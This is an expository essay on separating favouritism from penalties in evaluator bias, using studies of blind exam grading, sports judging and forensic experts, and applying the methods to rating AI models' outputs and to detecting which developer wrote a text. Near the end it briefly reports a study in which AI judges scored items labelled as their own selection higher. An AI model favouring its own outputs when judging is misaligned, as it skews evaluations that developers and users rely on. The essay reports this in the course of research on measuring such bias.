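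The French government abandoned the policy in 2015, partly because of these results. Those results may not hold where anonymity is compulsory. *Anatomy of An Anonymous Hiring Pilot* describes a Finnish trial in which anonymity helped applicants with foreign names, and suggests that earlier studies may have found otherwise because managers could opt in.

### Names that help women in Australia

In the Australian public service, hiding names removed an advantage for women. Hiscox, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Going blind to see more clearly*, asked more than 2,100 officials at 14 agencies to pick five of 16 candidates for an imaginary senior post. One group saw CVs with numbers instead of names. Another saw the same CVs with eight women's and eight men's names, and a third saw them with the sexes swapped, so that Gary Richards became Wendy Richards. Every CV therefore appeared with a woman's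 name, a man's name and no name, so differences in the candidates' qualifications can't explain the result.

Officials were 2.9% more likely to shortlist a CV with a woman's name than the same CV with a number, and 3.2% less likely to shortlist it with a man's name. Both differences are statistically significant but small. Hiscox and colleagues don't make clear whether these figures are percentage points or relative changes. If they are relative, the advantage for women is less than 1 percentage point, because choosing five of 16 candidates gives each an average chance of 31%. The one candidate identified as Indigenous was 22.2% more likely to be shortlisted with a woman's name than with a number. Human resources officials were 9% more likely to shortlist women when they could see the names.

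Hiscox and colleagues describe this as "subtle affirmative action". Women made up 59% of the service but only 43% of its top grade, and the service had adopted a strategy to correct such imbalances in 2016. Officials who favoured women may have been pursuing their employer's aim. A blind-open comparison measures the effect of that aim along with any private preference.

The officials may also have behaved better than usual because they knew they were in a study. Hiscox and colleagues found the same result after excluding the few participants who seemed to have guessed the study's purpose, and a later survey suggested that the volunteers' views on diversity were typical of their colleagues'. Neither check shows what the officials would do when filling a real post.

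### Inference from reputation

Economists distinguish prejudice from statistical discrimination, in which an evaluator uses the average record of a group to judge one of its members. Gary Becker analysed the first as a taste in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957). Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain set out a standard model of the second in 1977. An evaluator who cannot judge an item perfectly combines two pieces of evidence:

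estimate = r·s + (1 − r)·m,

where s is the score the item seems to deserve by itself, m is the average quality of work from that source, and r is the reliability of the evaluator's own impression, from 0 for a pure guess to 1 for certainty. With r at 0.5, a paper that looks like a 6 and comes from a company whose papers average 7 gets 6.5. This is the same arithmetic that can produce false alarms in the conference experiment, except that here the reviewer uses it deliberately, and the name really does change the verdict.

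A blind-open comparison detects both statistical discrimination and prejudice, without distinguishing between them. Even an inference that is accurate on average can be unfair to an individual, because an excellent paper from an obscure university loses credit when other papers from there are weaker on average. Tomkins and colleagues considered whether reviewers should use an institution's reputation when choosing papers to be a question of ethics and policy.

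Agreement among evaluators who see names does not show whether the names inform or bias them. According to Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022), reviewers of the same conference paper disagreed more when they could not see the authors' names. Seeing the names may have increased agreement by giving reviewers useful information or by triggering a prejudice they shared.

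The same ambiguity arises when a rater knows a developer's record of factual errors. Suppose that 10% of developer A's answers about drug interactions have contained an error, compared with 30% of developer B's, and that the rater has time to catch only half of the errors. When the rater finds no error in an answer, there is still a 5% chance that it contains one if it came from A (0.05 ÷ 0.95) and an 18% chance if it came from B (0.15 ÷ 0.85). If a correct answer deserves 7 points and a faulty one 3, the rater should expect such an answer to be worth 6.8 points from A and 6.3 from B. When the origin is hidden and each developer supplies half the answers, such an answer gets 6.6 whichever developer wrote it. The label effect is therefore half a point in A's favour, which would look the same as loyalty if the rater worked for A.

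Researchers could separate the two by having specialists check every answer and giving raters the results in both the blind and the open condition. Raters would then learn nothing more about errors from the developer's record, so any remaining label effect must come from something else.

Where full checking is too expensive, a researcher could show raters the developer's error rate without its name. One group would see only the answer, a second would also see the error rate, and a third would see both and the name. If B's answer scores 6.6 in the first group, 6.3 in the second and 6.0 in the third, the error rate lowers the score by 0.3 points and the name lowers it by another 0.3. The name's effect would still not prove prejudice, because raters may associate the name with other things, such as a reputation for leaving out important warnings.

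With a reference standard, a researcher can test grades that raters have already given by comparing the true quality of answers that received the same open grade. If raters drew accurate inferences, A's and B's answers should be equally good on average. If they favoured A, its answers should be worse than B's at the same grade. But raters with outdated beliefs would produce the same pattern. If B's latest model makes errors in only 10% of its answers and raters still assume its predecessor's rate of 30%, they will grade it too low. Telling some of the raters the current error rate would show how much of the gap comes from the outdated belief.

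## Do evaluators favour their own group or mark down others?

In the essay prize, the estimated bias was 3 marks in Northfield's favour. That figure compares two groups, so we can't tell from it whether the jurors gave Northfield essays marks they hadn't earned or took marks away from everyone else. The difference hardly matters in a contest with one winner, because the ranking is the same either way. It matters when a mark counts by itself, as with a pass mark, because favouritism would let weak Northfield essays pass, while a penalty would make good essays from elsewhere fail.

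Feld and his colleagues designed the Maastricht exam experiment to measure favouring one's own group separately from marking down others. They could do this because they hid students' names at random and knew whether each grader and student belonged to the same group.

### Yellow sheets on the front desks

In June 2012, 51% of the students and 22% of the academic staff at Maastricht's School of Business and Economics were German. Most of its courses then required students to write their names on exams. Students sat their finals in a conference hall with blocks of desks 5 columns wide and usually 10 rows deep. The Exams Office had assigned desks down the columns in order of student number, so every row held a mixture of newer and older students. Invigilators, who did no grading, put yellow sheets on the desks in the first three rows of each block, telling students to write their student number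 but not their name.

A little over 80% of these students complied. Feld and colleagues compared students by where they sat, regardless of whether they complied, because students who overlook an instruction may also write worse exams. They report that correcting for non-compliance made little difference.

The data cover 1,495 exams from 25 courses, 452 of them from the front rows. The 42 graders often split an exam by question, so there are 9,330 separately graded answers. Feld and colleagues put the scores for each question on a common scale, measured in standard deviations, and sorted the answers into four cells.

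| Student's nationality | Name visible | Name withheld | Effect of the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the grader's | 0.289 | 0.124 | +0.165 |
| Different from the grader's | 0.183 | 0.155 | +0.028 |

The scores allow for the nationalities of students and graders, so only the differences between cells have a clear meaning. Feld and colleagues define two of these differences:

- Endophilia, or favouritism towards one's own group, is the named score minus the unnamed score for students of the grader's nationality: 0.289 − 0.124 = 0.165.
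- Exophobia, or a penalty for outsiders, is the unnamed score minus the named score for all other students: 0.155 − 0.183 = −0.028.

Feld explains in the University of Gothenburg's *Being extra nice to your own group will often automatically disadvantage others* that he and his colleagues made up the two words because the usual phrases were longer. Evaluators can also have the opposite preferences, favouring the other group or marking down their own. *Measuring Discrimination in Education* describes an experiment where teachers graded exams whose cover sheets carried a randomly assigned caste. Only the low-caste teachers marked down low-caste children.

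### Own nationality gains, others lose nothing

Students who shared the grader's nationality gained 0.165 standard deviations when their names were visible, enough to lift a median answer to the 57th percentile. Chance alone would produce an effect this large about 3% of the time. Other students also gained slightly when their names were visible, but by an amount well within the range of chance. Feld and colleagues conclude that the graders favoured their own nationality and did not discriminate against other nationalities.

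Both estimates are imprecise. Their p-values imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.01 to 0.3 for the favouritism and −0.12 to +0.06 for the penalty, so a modest penalty is still possible. Adding the two estimates gives the ordinary difference-in-differences, 0.165 − 0.028 = 0.137.

There was no clear effect by gender. When named, students of the grader's own sex gained 0.076 and students of the other sex gained 0.038, but neither gain was statistically significant.

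Graders may also have used the name as evidence about the student. German students at Maastricht had a reputation for hard work and got better grades than Dutch students. A grader who relied on that reputation would raise the marks of students with German names and lower those of students with Dutch names, whatever the grader's own nationality. Feld and colleagues found that Dutch students gained 0.185 from a visible name if the grader was Dutch and 0.024 if not. They argue that reputation cannot explain why Dutch graders favoured the group with the weaker record. This argument is convincing but limited.

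The German figures fit the reputation story better. German students gained 0.133 from German graders and 0.125 from everyone else. Feld and colleagues describe the 0.125 as generosity by German graders towards outsiders, but they also write that their equation separates answers by the student's nationality. If so, the 0.125 is for German students graded by non-Germans, and nearly all the own-group bias in the study comes from Dutch graders and Dutch students. This is only a possibility, because the differences between the nationalities are not statistically significant.

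Other breakdowns show where the favouritism was strongest:

- It was 0.280 when the grader had not taught the student and 0.060 when the grader had.
- It was 0.334 among graders near the bottom of the students' teaching evaluations and about zero among those near the top.
- It was 0.255 on exams with little mathematics and −0.030 on mathematical ones.

The difference was statistically significant only for mathematics. Feld and colleagues had expected more bias where answers are ambiguous, and the lack of favouritism in mathematics fits that expectation. But on the mathematics exams, students of other nationalities gained 0.142 when their names were visible. It is hard to see why graders would favour them in the subject that leaves the least room for judgment, so some of these patterns are probably noise.

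### If graders guess

The separate estimates assume that graders treat an unnamed exam neutrally, with neither the bonus for their own group nor the penalty for others. Feld and colleagues defend this by arguing that the bias was probably unconscious. The graders had no reason to favour anyone, and those who discussed the results agreed that nationality should not count. Grading is also tiring and done against a deadline, and psychologists have found that unconscious associations affect judgment under these conditions. A student number presumably doesn't trigger such associations the way a name can.

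A consciously biased grader might also adjust the marks of unnamed exams. Suppose a grader takes 10 marks off every exam by a foreigner and adds nothing for compatriots, who make up 20% of the class. An unnamed exam has an 80% chance of being a foreigner's, so the grader takes off 8 marks. Compatriots then score 8 marks more with their names than without, and foreigners score 2 marks less. A researcher who assumes that unnamed exams are marked neutrally will report favouritism of 8 marks and a penalty of 2, although the grader gave compatriots no extra marks and penalised foreigners by 10.

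In general, let e be the favouritism, x the penalty and p the share of exams by the grader's own group. A grader who guesses from these shares adjusts an unnamed exam by

u = p·e − (1 − p)·x.

The two measured differences are then

own group, named minus unnamed: e − u = (1 − p)(e + x)

others, unnamed minus named: u + x = p(e + x).

Both contain only the sum e + x. The researcher can recover that sum by adding them, since u cancels out, but cannot separate e from x using the data. The apparent split depends entirely on the make-up of the class, so when the grader's own group is small, even a pure penalty against others looks mostly like favouritism.

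If every grader guessed in this way, the measured penalty divided by the measured favouritism would equal p ÷ (1 − p). Feld and colleagues tested that prediction. Germans and Dutch each made up about 35% of the students, so for a German or Dutch grader the sum of 0.137 should split into favouritism of about 0.09 and a penalty of about 0.05. The observed values were 0.165 and −0.028. They rejected the prediction with p-values of 0.053 for nationality and 0.027 for gender.

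Feld and colleagues overstate this result when they call it very strong evidence against such guessing. The p-value for nationality narrowly misses the usual threshold of 0.05, and tests of a ratio are unreliable when the denominator is as uncertain as it is here. The test also addresses only the extreme case in which every grader guesses.

They therefore considered a mixture, in which a share α of graders guess and the rest are neutral. With D for the measured favouritism and S for the sum, their equations give

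e = [D − α(1 − p)·S] ÷ (1 − α).

If half the graders guess and p is 0.35, the true favouritism is (0.165 − 0.5 × 0.65 × 0.137) ÷ 0.5 = 0.24, more than the study measured. Dividing by 1 − α also increases the uncertainty. Feld and colleagues found that the favouritism stays statistically significant until α exceeds 0.5. They consider 0.5 an upper limit for α because psychologists have found that people tend to neglect overall shares when judging individual cases, but Feld and colleagues admit that they cannot prove this limit.

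The same calculation gives a penalty of 0.137 − 0.24 = −0.10, which means that graders would also have been adding a tenth of a standard deviation to the exams of students of other nationalities. Graders may have favoured everyone whose name they could see, but it is at least as likely that they were harsher on exams without names.

### Annoyance, look-ups and handwriting

If graders marked down every unnamed exam equally, favouritism would look larger and the penalty for outsiders would look smaller, by the same amount. If every unnamed exam at Maastricht lost 0.10 standard deviations, the true favouritism would be 0.065 and the true penalty for outsiders 0.072. The sum would still be 0.137, but the study's main conclusion would be wrong.

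The Exams Office had told course coordinators that it was testing a new procedure, so they knew in advance that some exams might carry only a number. Four graders admitted in the survey that they were annoyed. If their annoyance had inflated the favouritism, leaving them out should have reduced it, but it rose to 0.255 in the smaller sample of 5,526 answers. This is reassuring, although the check depends on graders noticing and admitting their annoyance.

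Another check in the study is less reassuring. Some exams included multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank questions, where a grader has no discretion and a name can make no difference. Students in the front rows scored about 0.2 points lower on both kinds of question, roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. Neither gap is statistically significant, the two groups had almost identical grades in earlier courses, and controlling for seat and earlier grades left the main results essentially unchanged. Scores on a whole set of questions are also not directly comparable with scores on single answers. But if the front rows were slightly weaker by chance, that would affect the estimates in the same way as annoyance would.

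Some graders may have defeated the anonymity by looking up student numbers, and the survey asked whether they had. In the 5,108 answers marked by graders who said they had not, favouritism by nationality was 0.151, close to the original figure. The gender results changed more. The small gain for students of the grader's own sex disappeared, while students of the other sex gained a statistically significant 0.145 when named. Feld and colleagues take this as a sign that look-ups had been hiding an effect. But it is one of many subgroup results, and leaving out the annoyed graders, who might have distorted the estimate in the other direction, produced much the same figure.

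Feld and colleagues argue that handwriting reveals a student's sex more readily than nationality, though they did not test how much it reveals. Because such clues in blind grading pull the estimates towards zero, this could help explain why the gender effects are smaller.

Nine staff members shown 50 of the students' names identified the sex correctly 90% of the time, but recognised German and Dutch names only about 65% of the time. Knowing a student's nationality may therefore have a larger effect than seeing the name.

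Some exams reveal the writer's group even without a name. In Israel's national school-leaving exams, the booklets carry only a student number and a school code, but most religious Jews write a short Aramaic acronym at the top of any document. Lavy, Sand and Shayo (2021), in *Discrimination between Religious and Non-Religious Groups*, used that habit to study bias in more than 3.5 million grades. Examiners graded students of their own level of religiosity about 0.01 standard deviations higher. The booklets are officially anonymous, but they could not serve as a neutral baseline because examiners could see the students' group.

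### A developer's staff as graders

Suppose that in-house raters at one AI developer grade its outputs and a rival's on a 7-point scale, and that a lottery decides which outputs show their origin. The four cells might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Output comes from | Origin shown | Origin hidden | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The raters' own developer | 5.6 | 5.4 | +0.2 |
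| The rival | 5.0 | 5.1 | −0.1 |

If the raters treat unlabelled outputs neutrally, favouritism is 0.2 and the penalty is 0.1. Together they account for the 0.3 that labels add to the gap between the developers. The other 0.3 of the labelled gap is also present in blind rating, and it mixes real quality with shared taste. If the developer requires a score of 5.5 for release, favouritism alone is enough to get its model released, while a penalty for the rival would not affect that decision.

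Neutrality is a less safe assumption here than at Maastricht, because a developer's employees may have a financial interest in the result, and someone who consciously wants the company's model to win has a reason to guess which outputs are its own. Many comparisons contain equal numbers of outputs from each side, so p is one half. Guessing raters would then produce measured favouritism and a measured penalty of 0.15 each, whatever the true mixture. An even split in an audit would therefore be weak evidence about whether raters favoured their own model or marked down others.

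Researchers could check for guessing by telling one group of raters that 20% of the unlabelled outputs come from their own developer and another group that 80% do, adding other outputs to make both statements true. Both groups would grade a common set of outputs, and neutral raters would give that set the same average score in either group. If everyone guessed from the stated shares, the second group's average would be 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 points higher, and a difference half that size would suggest that about half of them were guessing. Raters who recognise a model by its style would need a separate correction.

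Leaving the label blank may affect the grade. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) showed 254 readers one of two very short stories, both written by Anthropic's Claude, and varied the author line. Readers estimated that the story took 148 minutes to write when the line named a human author, 6 minutes when it named Claude and 75 minutes when there was no line. Readers without a label therefore still formed a view of how the story was made, and they gave the lowest ratings, 4.37 out of 7, compared with 4.52 for the AI label and 4.72 for the human one. These differences could easily be chance, but a researcher who treated the blank as neutral would have to conclude that readers favoured both kinds of author. Todasco and Cesare point out that a line such as "Author: Anonymous" would have made a cleaner comparison.

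Feld and colleagues suggest another baseline, a third group towards which evaluators are demonstrably neutral. For AI raters, this might be a university's model that competes with nobody, if researchers could independently show that the raters are neutral towards it.

A study can't separate favouring one group from marking down the other if raters only choose the better of two outputs, because any credit to one counts against the other. In *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025), 556 people chose between passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau, in English translation, and GPT-4's versions of the same exercises. They chose the AI passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% with swapped labels. The labels changed their choices, but the percentages would be the same whether people were rewarding the human label or punishing the AI one.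 To separate the two, raters must score each output by itself, as AI judges did in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). On average, those judges scored items higher when they were labelled "your own selection" than when they were unlabelled, and lower when they were attributed to another language model.

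## How can bias be measured when the judges can see whom they are judging?

Ski jumpers can't compete behind a screen, so researchers test whether sports judges favour athletes from their own countries by comparing the judges with one another. Several judges score each performance, and often one of them comes from the athlete's country. If that judge gives a higher score than the others, the quality of the performance can't explain the difference, because they all saw the same one. AI outputs may call for the same approach, because removing an output's label doesn't remove the model's style.

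### One performance, several judges

A judge who scores a compatriot above the rest of the panel may simply be generous to everyone. Imagine a German judge who gives German riders an average of 74, while the other judges give the same rides 72. The German judge also gives foreign riders 71 where the others give 70. One of the 2 extra points is then general leniency, and the other is favouritism:

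(74 − 72) − (71 − 70) = 1 point.

This is another difference-in-differences, with two kinds of judge in place of the blind and open conditions. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, put the calculation into an equation for freeski halfpipe, in which skiers perform tricks in a long channel of snow:

score = θ + λ + d·C,

where θ is a separate constant for each run, λ is a separate constant for each judge in each season, and C is 1 when the judge and the skier share a nationality. The constant θ absorbs everything about the run that affects all the judges alike, including its difficulty, any falls and the skier's fame. Unlike Goldin and Rouse, the researchers need not assume that a performer's ability stays constant, because the judges are scoring a single run.

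Statisticians call a design crossed when every group of evaluators grades the same items from every source. Sports competitions come close, since each judge normally scores all the athletes. Researchers have also run crossed studies with AI judges.

*National bias in international sports judging* (Braeunig, 2025) reviews 34 studies that tested whether judges favour compatriots. Twenty-eight found at least some sign of it, but half of the 34 did not account for differences in how lenient judges are. The 12 strongest studies, which controlled for leniency in a regression, all found favouritism in at least one sport. The estimates Braeunig could compare ranged from 13% to 50% of the within-performance standard deviation, which measures how much judges typically disagree about one performance.

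There is much less evidence that judges mark down their compatriots' rivals. Only six studies looked for it, and only one of them both allowed for leniency and found an effect. The penalty in that study was 5% to 7% of the same standard deviation, and it appeared only in women's artistic and rhythmic gymnastics. Sports judges, like the graders at Maastricht, seem mainly to favour their own side.

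### Dressage and ski jumping

In dressage, riders guide horses through set movements, and men and women compete against each other. Sandberg (2018), in *Competing Identities*, could therefore test for favouritism by nationality and by sex in the same competitions. Her working paper used 89,124 scores from top-level events between 2007 and 2012, with two scores from each of five judges for every ride. Judges favoured riders of their own nationality, by about 24% of the standard deviation of scores within a performance, according to Krumer and colleagues. They favoured neither sex on average. This makes the nationality result more credible, because it shows that the method doesn't always give a positive result.

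In ski jumping, five judges each rate a jump's style out of 20, and a study of the 2001/02 season found that they favoured compatriots. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2022), in *Nationalistic bias among international experts*, replicated this finding using data from all World Cup, World Championship and Olympic competitions from 2010/11 to 2016/17. The bias was larger among judges from more corrupt countries. Science Norway's *Ski jumping judges favour contestants from their own nations* reports that the data comprised 76,775 scores from 203 competitions. Russian judges gave compatriots 0.22 points more than the other judges did, which is a large difference because the standard deviation of scores for the same jump is only 0.3. Among judges from the 12 countries with the most data, only the Norwegians and Finns did not favour their own jumpers.

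Whether such a bias counts as large depends on what it is compared with. Schneemann, Scholten and Deutscher (2018), in *The Impact of Age on Nationality Bias*, analysed 14,180 scores from two of the same seasons and found that judges gave compatriots about 0.07 points extra. They called this rather small because it is a twelfth of the standard deviation of all style scores. But that standard deviation, 0.82, mostly reflects differences in quality between jumps. Judges differ by 0.3 over a single jump, and 0.07 is about a quarter of that, which is close to the figure for dressage. To tell whether the bias changes who wins, it should instead be compared with the margin between competitors, which can be tiny. In December 2020 the Norwegian jumper Halvor Egner Granerud missed a world title by half a point. Likewise, a bias of 0.1 on a 7-point scale would matter little between a good model and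 a poor one, but could reverse the order of two leading models.

When freeski organisers averaged all five judges' scores, judges gave compatriots an extra 0.365 points out of 100. The compatriot judge gave the highest of the five scores 28% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if no judge were biased. From the 2018/19 season the organisers used six or seven judges and dropped the highest and lowest scores, and the estimated bias fell to 0.125 points. Krumer and colleagues say the new rule made judges more sincere. That is plausible, but the fall of 0.240 points has a standard error of 0.168, so it could be due to chance. Of the ten subgroups they examined, only the men's finals show a statistically significant fall. The organisers also introduced an automatic alert for outlying scores at about the same time.

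### When the other judges adjust too

The comparison uses the other judges as a neutral baseline, but Sandberg found that they also gave higher scores to riders who shared a nationality with another judge on the panel. A German rider, for example, would get higher scores from the Danish and Dutch judges when a German judge was on the panel.

When a compatriot on the panel also influences the other judges' scores, those scores are no longer an unbiased baseline. Suppose a German judge adds 1 point for a German rider. If the other four judges don't change their scores, a researcher will measure a bias of 1 point, and the rider's average will rise by 0.2. If the other four add 0.4 each, the measured bias will fall to 0.6, although the rider's average will rise by (1 + 4 × 0.4) ÷ 5 = 0.52 points. If they instead subtract 0.4 each to offset the favouritism, the measured bias will rise to 1.4,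 although the rider's average will fall by 0.12.

According to Braeunig, the earlier ski-jumping study found that judges offset their colleagues' favouritism, while figure-skating judges reinforced it. Krumer and colleagues found neither pattern in their larger ski-jumping sample. In dressage, judges may be trading votes, or they may feel some loyalty to the panel or be reluctant to give a score that stands out.

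Measuring the colleagues' adjustments requires performances with no compatriot on the panel, which again means comparing different performances. In men's freeski before the rule change, judges gave foreign skiers an average of 56.5 points when a colleague shared the skier's nationality and 49.0 when nobody on the panel did. Part of that gap probably arises because countries with strong skiers supply more of the judges. *Let Them Be the Judge of That* (Wolframm, 2023) has the same problem with its 510 dressage scores. Riders with a compatriot elsewhere on the panel scored higher, but the study controlled for the quality of the ride only through the world ranking of horse and rider, their starting order and whether they were competing at home. A better comparison would use the same riders' scores from different panels.

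Hiding the judges' identities doesn't solve the problem. After vote-trading scandals at the 1998 and 2002 Olympics, the International Skating Union stopped revealing which judge had given which mark. In *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, Zitzewitz (2012) could therefore measure only a skater's total advantage from having a compatriot on the panel, which combines favouritism and vote trading. That advantage rose slightly after the reform.

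A study of bias among AI raters should record who gave each grade and prevent raters from seeing or discussing one another's grades. The shared chat room in the InstructGPT project helped make raters consistent, but in a study of bias it would let one group's preferences spread to the comparison group.

### Loyalty or training?

Judges may give compatriots extra points because they share their taste, rather than out of loyalty. Judges and athletes from the same country often learn the sport within the same system, and judges help to train athletes and advise their coaches. Braeunig explains that this can give them common ideas of good style, so that a judge sincerely prefers how compatriots perform. This is the shared-taste effect in another setting, and a comparison between judges, unlike a blind-open comparison, counts it as part of the bias.

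Some of the dressage evidence suggests that judges favour riders from their own country out of loyalty. The favouritism was strongest in championships and team competitions, where nationality is most prominent. A judge's training is the same at every event, so shared taste alone doesn't explain the increase. But evidence from other sports is mixed on whether the bias grows with the stakes, and the increase in dressage doesn't show how much of the bias at other events comes from taste.

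Researchers can randomly assign employers, though not nationalities. Daniel Murrie and Marcus Boccaccini had noticed that psychologists on opposite sides of American court cases gave the same offenders different risk scores. Lawyers might have chosen experts who already favoured their side, or the experts might have shifted their scores towards the side that hired them. Murrie and Boccaccini explain in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (2014) that only a true experiment could separate these two explanations.

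They and two colleagues ran one, which Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, report. They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training on two standard risk-assessment instruments in return for some paid work. The fullest account of the procedure is Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*:

1. The researchers recruited 118 experts and trained all of them in the same way.
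2. About three weeks later, 108 returned to score the files of sex offenders for $100 a file.
3. A real lawyer spent 15 minutes briefing each expert. He told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence.
4. The experts then scored the same files, which came from real past cases.

On a checklist for psychopathy, the prosecution's experts scored each of the three main offenders about 3 points higher on average than the defence's experts did. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a trial would, the prosecution's score was more than 6 points higher in 29% of the pairs, which ordinary disagreement would produce less than 3% of the time. The differences were smaller on the second instrument, which leaves less to the scorer's judgment. The largest effect in the study was 0.85 standard deviations, which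 means the average prosecution expert would give a higher score than about 80% of the defence's experts.

The experts had the same training and were assigned to sides at random, so neither shared taste nor prior opinion can explain the difference. Only four of the 108 guessed that the case was invented. Most of the experts thought that other kinds of expert were more prone to such bias than they were, so asking raters whether they favour their employer would probably reveal little.

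Outside the laboratory, people also choose whom to work for, which adds to the effect. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about death-penalty cases. Eighteen would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and none would do the reverse. Those eighteen were more opposed to the death penalty than the psychologists who would work for anyone. People who join an AI developer may similarly have preferred its models beforehand. If so, a difference between in-house and outside raters would partly reflect that preference.

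Murrie and his colleagues had no neutral group, so the 3-point difference doesn't show which side's experts shifted their scores. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) included one. In that study, 159 psychologists and psychology students judged an allegation of child abuse after being told, at random, that they were working for the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. The average credibility ratings were 20 out of 100 from the defence's experts, 27 from the victim's side and 28 from the court's. These averages suggest that only the defence's experts shifted, but differences this large would arise by chance 6% of the time. The clearest effect was on which evidence the participants considered most important, and there too neither side differed significantly from the court's experts. Earlier attempts to induce allegiance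 with letters from the two sides had also given mixed results, so the effect may depend on the setting. Murrie's experts were paid and met a lawyer, which may have made their allegiance feel more real than Otzipka and Volbert's online survey could.

A similar experiment is possible with AI raters, since contractors on platforms such as Mercor may not know who the client is. A researcher could randomly assign them to projects for developer A or developer B, tell them which developer they are working for, and have everyone grade the same outputs before any training. This would isolate the effect of loyalty to a client. It would probably understate the loyalty of permanent staff, who may own shares in the company and have friends who built the model.

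### Shared institutions

Grant reviewers sometimes judge applicants from their own institution, a tie closer to employment than shared nationality is. Krumer and colleagues cite Kwon (2021) and Sandström and Hällsten (2008) as evidence that researchers are more likely to win a grant when someone from their institution is on the panel. This fits the idea that evaluators favour their own organisation, but it could have other causes. Strong universities may supply both good applicants and many panel members, and the other reviewers may defer to a colleague who knows the applicant. To isolate favouritism, a researcher would need to compare the affiliated reviewer's score with the others' scores for the same proposal, allowing for how generously each reviewer usually scores.

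### Two developers and three groups of raters

With two AI developers, the obvious crossed study has A's raters and B's raters grade the same outputs from both. Let Q be the amount by which A's outputs are truly better, m the amount that A's raters add to A's lead, and n the amount that B's raters take off it. The leads they report are

A's raters: Q + m

B's raters: Q − n.

Subtracting the second from the first gives m + n. True quality cancels out, and so does general leniency, since a strict group marks both developers down equally. But two equations can't determine three unknowns, so the study can't show how much of the bias belongs to each group. Adding a third group, of outside raters, supplies the missing equation if they are neutral, because the lead they report then equals Q.

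Here are some invented averages on a 7-point scale:

| Graded by | A's outputs | B's outputs | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's raters | 5.6 | 5.0 | +0.6 |
| B's raters | 5.2 | 5.3 | −0.1 |
| Outside raters | 5.3 | 5.1 | +0.2 |

The first two rows give m + n = 0.6 − (−0.1) = 0.7. A's model could be 0.6 better, with all the bias in B's raters, or 0.1 worse, with all the bias in A's raters. More raters and more outputs would make the 0.7 more precise but wouldn't show how much of it belongs to each group. The average of the two leads, 0.25, is Q + (m − n) ÷ 2, which equals Q only if the two groups are equally biased. With the third row, Q is 0.2, so m is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 and n is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3.

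In open grading, m is the label effect plus shared taste. In perfectly blind grading, it is shared taste alone.

Outside raters alone can't show whether A's raters favour A or mark down B. A's raters scored A's outputs 0.3 higher than the outsiders did and B's outputs 0.1 lower, but they may be more generous in general. That generosity can be measured by having both sets of raters score a neutral third group, as Feld and colleagues suggested. Suppose that A's raters give a university model's outputs 5.0 and the outsiders give them 4.8. A's raters are then 0.2 more generous, and subtracting this from their averages leaves 5.4 for A and 4.8 for B. The outsiders' averages were 5.3 and 5.1, so A's raters gave their own developer a bonus of 0.1 and the rival a penalty of 0.3.

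The estimates of m and n depend on the outside raters being impartial, but these raters may use A's chatbot every day and have grown used to its style. If that adds 0.1 to the lead they report, the true lead is 0.1, m is 0.5 and n is 0.2. The sum is still 0.7, but the study has underestimated the bias of A's raters and overestimated that of B's raters.

Even independent outsiders can be wrong. Suppose the outputs are computer programs, and A trains its raters to run each program before grading it, while the outside raters only read the code. If B's programs look tidy but fail more often, A's raters may be right to report a lead of 0.6, and the outsiders may report only 0.2 because they missed the failures. The crossed design would still attribute 0.4 points of bias to A's raters, because it measures only how far the groups differ. A reference standard, such as a test of whether each program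 works, could show which group is correct.

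## Can the origin of a model's output be hidden from the person grading it?

Raters can recognise a model by its style even when the developer's name is hidden. The more often they do, the more a blind comparison understates the name's effect on ratings.

### What software can tell

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, could tell which model wrote an answer. They gave the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, and trained the classifier on 10,000 answers from each. It identified the right model for 97.1% of new answers, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Word choice and formatting both gave clues. Accuracy was still 88.9% after the researchers shuffled the words of every answer, and 73.1% when they kept only formatting such as headings and bullet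 points.

A classifier trained on one generation of models does worse on the next. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the oldest of four versions of each of five model families, and tested them on newer versions and on kinds of text missing from the training data. The score for Sun and colleagues' method fell from 99.6% to 65.3% when both the version and the kind of text changed. A new method, which calculates how probable the text would be in each family's style, reached 74.3%.

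The strongest language models now need no special training to recognise which developer's model wrote a text, at least for some developers. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, gave five of them stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 developers, one text at a time and without a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right developer for 97.5% to 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their explanations cited habits such as Claude's spaces around dashes and GPT's missing Oxford commas. The three models were right about the other eight developers at most 35% of the time. They also hardly ever named the exact model, but that matters little here because a rater who favours an employer only needs to recognise the company.

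Some of the mistakes were consistent. The same three models attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, to Claude, possibly because Moonshot had trained it on Claude's outputs. An Anthropic rater who favoured Claude and made the same mistake would end up favouring Kimi. But related models can still differ detectably, as Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) found in *Every Model Leaves a Trace* for variants adapted from a single base model.

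### What people can tell

Most studies of human readers test whether they can tell AI writing from human writing, and the answer depends on who is reading. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 participants could not reliably distinguish news texts by six language models from human ones. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), the majority vote of five readers who often write with language models was wrong about only 1 of 300 articles.

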